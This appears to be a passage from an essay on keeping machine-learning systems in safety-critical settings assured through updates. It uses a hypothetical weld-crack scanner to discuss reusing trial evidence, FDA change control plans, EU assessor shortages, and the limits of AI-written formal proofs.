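On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a new configuration file with a flaw that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Many of them had to be restarted by hand, and estimates put the damage at over $5 billion. Shaw (2026) recounts in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that the company had validated its last code release in February. The program had worked well since then, and the company had sent out only new data.

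Changes that leave the code untouched matter for learned models because so much of their behaviour comes from data. For example, a developer who raises a weld scanner's detection threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 changes only one number, but the scanner may then miss more cracks.

Correcting an error in a model can make results wrong for users who already compensate for it. Shaw describes software for measuring semiconductor wafers in which some users had discovered a bug and adjusted for it. When the developers fixed the bug, those users' results became wrong in the other direction. Similarly, if analysts at the hypothetical plant know that the scanner overestimates the depth of cracks by a fifth, they may subtract a fifth from its figures. If they kept doing so after an update corrected the error, they would underestimate the depth of every crack.

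An update doesn't make all the evidence worthless. If the developer retrains the plant's scanner and nothing else changes, the position is roughly this:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Analysis of the hazards and of the cost of a missed crack | Still valid if the plant uses the scanner in the same way |
| Specimens with known cracks | Still usable if the developer hasn't seen them |
| Results of the blind trial | Apply only to the old version |
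| Proofs about the network | The required property is the same, but a tool has to prove it again |
| Tests of a leak sensor that closes a valve | Still valid, because the sensor doesn't use the model |
| Checks on how analysts respond to the scanner's marks | Doubtful if the new version makes different mistakes |

A practical advantage of a well-designed guard is that a developer can replace the model behind it without retesting the guard.

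Trial results are the most expensive evidence to lose when a model is updated. Tan points out that a statistical guarantee holds only for the tested configuration. Strictly, the count of successful trials therefore resets to zero after every update.

That seems wasteful if the update was small. One compromise is to count each old result as a fraction w of a new one, which statisticians call a power prior. Recall that a scanner has to find 29 out of 29 cracks to demonstrate 90 percent detection. If the old version found all 40 cracks in its trial, the new version has to find enough cracks to satisfy

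40w + new cracks ≥ 29

The last column of this table gives the chance of accepting a new version when the update has reduced the share of cracks it detects to 80 percent.

| Weight of each old crack (w) | New cracks needed | Chance that the damaged version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 19 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 80% |

Choosing a high weight means assuming that the update did no serious harm, which the new trial was supposed to test. Engineers would need some other reason to believe this, and a developer's assurance that the change was minor is a poor reason.

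A better way to use old evidence is to measure the difference between the versions. The plant can run both of them on the same recordings and apply a simple identity:

new misses = old misses + cracks that only the old version marks − cracks that only the new version marks

Cracks that both versions mark, or that both miss, don't affect the difference between the versions' miss counts. Analysts therefore need to read only the scans on which the versions disagree. Suppose the old version misses five of the plant's 100 cracks and the two versions disagree on 150 of the 10,000 scans. The analysts find two cracks that only the old version marked and four that only the new one marked. The new version then misses 5 + 2 − 4, or three, cracks. At £20 a scan, reading the 150 scans costs £3,000, compared with £200,000 for all 10,000.

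The answer is only as accurate as the original estimate of five, and analysts may overlook some cracks in the 150 scans. But the comparison uses the plant's own pipes and would quickly expose a badly damaged version of the model.

The laboratory can also repeat its blind trial easily, because the scanner reads recordings and doesn't need the steel specimens again. But the developer may gradually learn what is in the test. To limit this, the laboratory could report only whether each version passed, and replace all the specimens after the first failure. For ten updates, it could then give each version that detects 90 percent of cracks or fewer at most a 0.5 percent chance of passing, which would keep the total chance of passing any such version under 5 percent. This takes 51 cracks, since 0.9⁵¹ is about 0.46 percent, whereas ten separate trials of 29 cracks would take 290.

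Most good models would also fail a test this strict. A scanner that detects 95 percent of cracks would find all 51 only 7 percent of the time. A practical scheme would therefore use more cracks and allow a few misses, but could still reuse the same recordings.

### Agreeing changes in advance

If a regulator had to approve every update from scratch, developers would have a reason to leave known faults in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme for medical devices that avoids this. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

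A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the weld scanner, a similar plan might read as follows:

1. The developer may retrain the model on new recordings of cracks in the steels and wall thicknesses it already covers. A new type of steel needs a full assessment.
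2. An outside laboratory runs each new version on its secret recordings. The version must meet the original detection requirement for every type of weld.
3. The plant runs the old and new versions side by side on its own scans, and analysts read every scan on which they disagree.
4. The plant keeps the old version and returns to it if false alarms rise or fall sharply after the update.

The second step compares every version with the original requirement to prevent small losses from accumulating across updates. If the plan only required each version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the one before, a scanner that started at 95 percent could fall to 85 percent after ten updates without breaking the rule.

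Change plans can leave updates without an independent check. The regulator reviews the plan once, and afterwards the manufacturer may be the only one who sees the test results for each update. The second step therefore includes a laboratory, although the FDA does not require one. This slows updates, but rerunning recorded scans is quick enough that the delay could be a few days.

A plan for changing the model also doesn't cover changes around it. Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and that people should require more confidence in them as this happens. The plant might buy the scanner to rank scans and start using it to clear them a year later, without any update to the model. ASME's guide VVUQ 50.1 helps here because it builds verification, validation and uncertainty quantification into a life-cycle approach to models. A plant that worked this way would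 list in advance the events that require it to reassess whether the scanner is good enough. The list should include a new probe, a new kind of pipe and a new role for the analysts.

### Too few checkers

All of this takes people who understand both machine learning and the equipment it affects. The National Engineering Policy Centre, in its response to the British government's consultation on AI, argued that regulators would need more skills and resources. The Miami footbridge collapsed after a checker without the right experience reviewed its design, even though the field had no shortage of qualified engineers.

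The EU has had to change its law partly because it lacked assessors. Legislators introduced a single application for notified bodies that want to assess AI as well as the products they already cover, such as medical devices. They also allowed existing notified bodies to assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months before they obtain a separate designation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, so this temporary power ends by late January 2028. Any notified body still waiting for its designation at that point would have to stop assessing high-risk AI just as demand is likely to be growing, because the rules for AI in products start to apply in August 2028.

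Another way to relieve a shortage is to require fewer assessments. The amended Act narrows what counts as a safety component, leaving out AI intended only for purposes such as convenience or better performance. This is reasonable for a program that adjusts the brightness of a screen. But the provider determines the intended purpose, so it has some influence over whether an outsider has to check its product.

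A EUROCAE working group is writing a standard for software in lower-risk aircraft to match effort to risk more closely. Developers often have to treat this software as Level C even when something between Levels C and D would suit the risk better, and less work on minor systems would leave more time for dangerous ones. The group also wants to cover the use of AI in such aircraft.

Frequent updates make the shortage much worse. Suppose a laboratory team needs six weeks to assess a weld scanner, so it can assess about eight a year. If 20 developers each release four versions a year, ten teams are needed to do the 80 assessments. If they release monthly, 30 teams are needed to do 240. With change plans, perhaps nine in ten of those monthly updates would need only a one-day repeat of the recorded trial. Three teams could then do the 24 full assessments, and a fourth could do the 216 short ones.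 These figures are invented, but they suggest that reducing the work per update can achieve more than any realistic amount of hiring.

### AI as builder and checker

AI makes the problem more urgent because it speeds up development. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour, six hours a day, would need 297 working days to read that many lines. A rewrite is easier to check than most programs because a checker can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, whereas a completely new program has no earlier version to compare against.

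AI also speeds up some kinds of checking. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

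These results support an argument that automated checking can close the gap:

1. Assessors can confirm a proof with a small, trusted checker, as with the certificates for neural networks.
2. AI can now write long proofs in days.
3. Developers could therefore supply a machine-checked proof with every new version of a program.
4. Assessors would no longer have to read the program, only the statement of what the proof establishes.

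The argument is strong for conventional software with a precise specification. Five years ago, the obvious objection would have been to its second step, but that objection is now much weaker.

The difficulty is in the fourth step. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anyone can compare that claim with its formal version, but "the scanner finds dangerous cracks" has no agreed formal version. Tan distinguishes the soundness of a checker from whether the formal requirement faithfully captures what engineers need. A manager's approval of the requirement doesn't make it faithful.

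Tan illustrates this with an analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar, divided into 17 units of work. An AI system wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable. But Tan had set a limit beforehand on how much the results could change as the mesh became finer, and there wasn't enough evidence that they stayed within it, so the workflow left the stresses for an engineer to judge instead of accepting them automatically. A similar rule could have helped the designers of Sleipner A. This was a single case run by the person who devised the method, so it can't show how often AI-written designs would pass the checks or how often the checks would miss a bad one.

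Shaw objects more broadly that much of what people need from a system never gets into the written requirements, because they don't think to mention it or don't know that they know it. She recalls a chemical company that moved its operators into a central control room with readings from the whole plant, then found it had less control than it expected. Operators had been noticing problems early from a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around. A specification based on the instruments would have left out these cues, and a perfect proof that the system met that specification would not have revealed the omission.

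She also reports that Ford is trying to rehire senior engineers after losing critical knowledge when it replaced people with AI. Automating junior work to solve the shortage of checkers risks a similar loss, because many engineers learn to judge the rest of the work by doing the junior work first.

AI also seems able to help with requirements, for example by searching accident reports for hazards that a specification omits or by asking operators what they notice, and better models will probably do this well. Shaw's point still applies to very capable AI. If nobody has recorded that operators smell for oil, no system that works only from documents can account for it. Someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk to the people near the pipes is acceptable, and answer for that decision.

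Automatic checkers can also have faults, and one fault could affect every laboratory that used the same checker, as happened to the verifiers in Sion and April's experiment.

How much automation speeds up an assessment depends on how the assessor's time is split between checking and judgement. Suppose a full assessment takes 60 days. The assessor spends 40 of them reading code, running tests and repeating calculations, and 20 judging the requirements, the hazards and the conditions in the plant. If software did the checking instantly, the assessment would still take 20 days. Assessors would be only three times as fast, and would fall behind developers who had become ten times as fast.

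But most updates don't raise all those questions again. If a retrained scanner does the same job on the same pipes, most of the judgements from the 20-day assessment still stand, and automatic tests could cover much of the rest in a day or two. If the plant wants to use the scanner on a new kind of pipe, or to stop reading the scans it clears, assessors need the 20 days even if the model hasn't changed.
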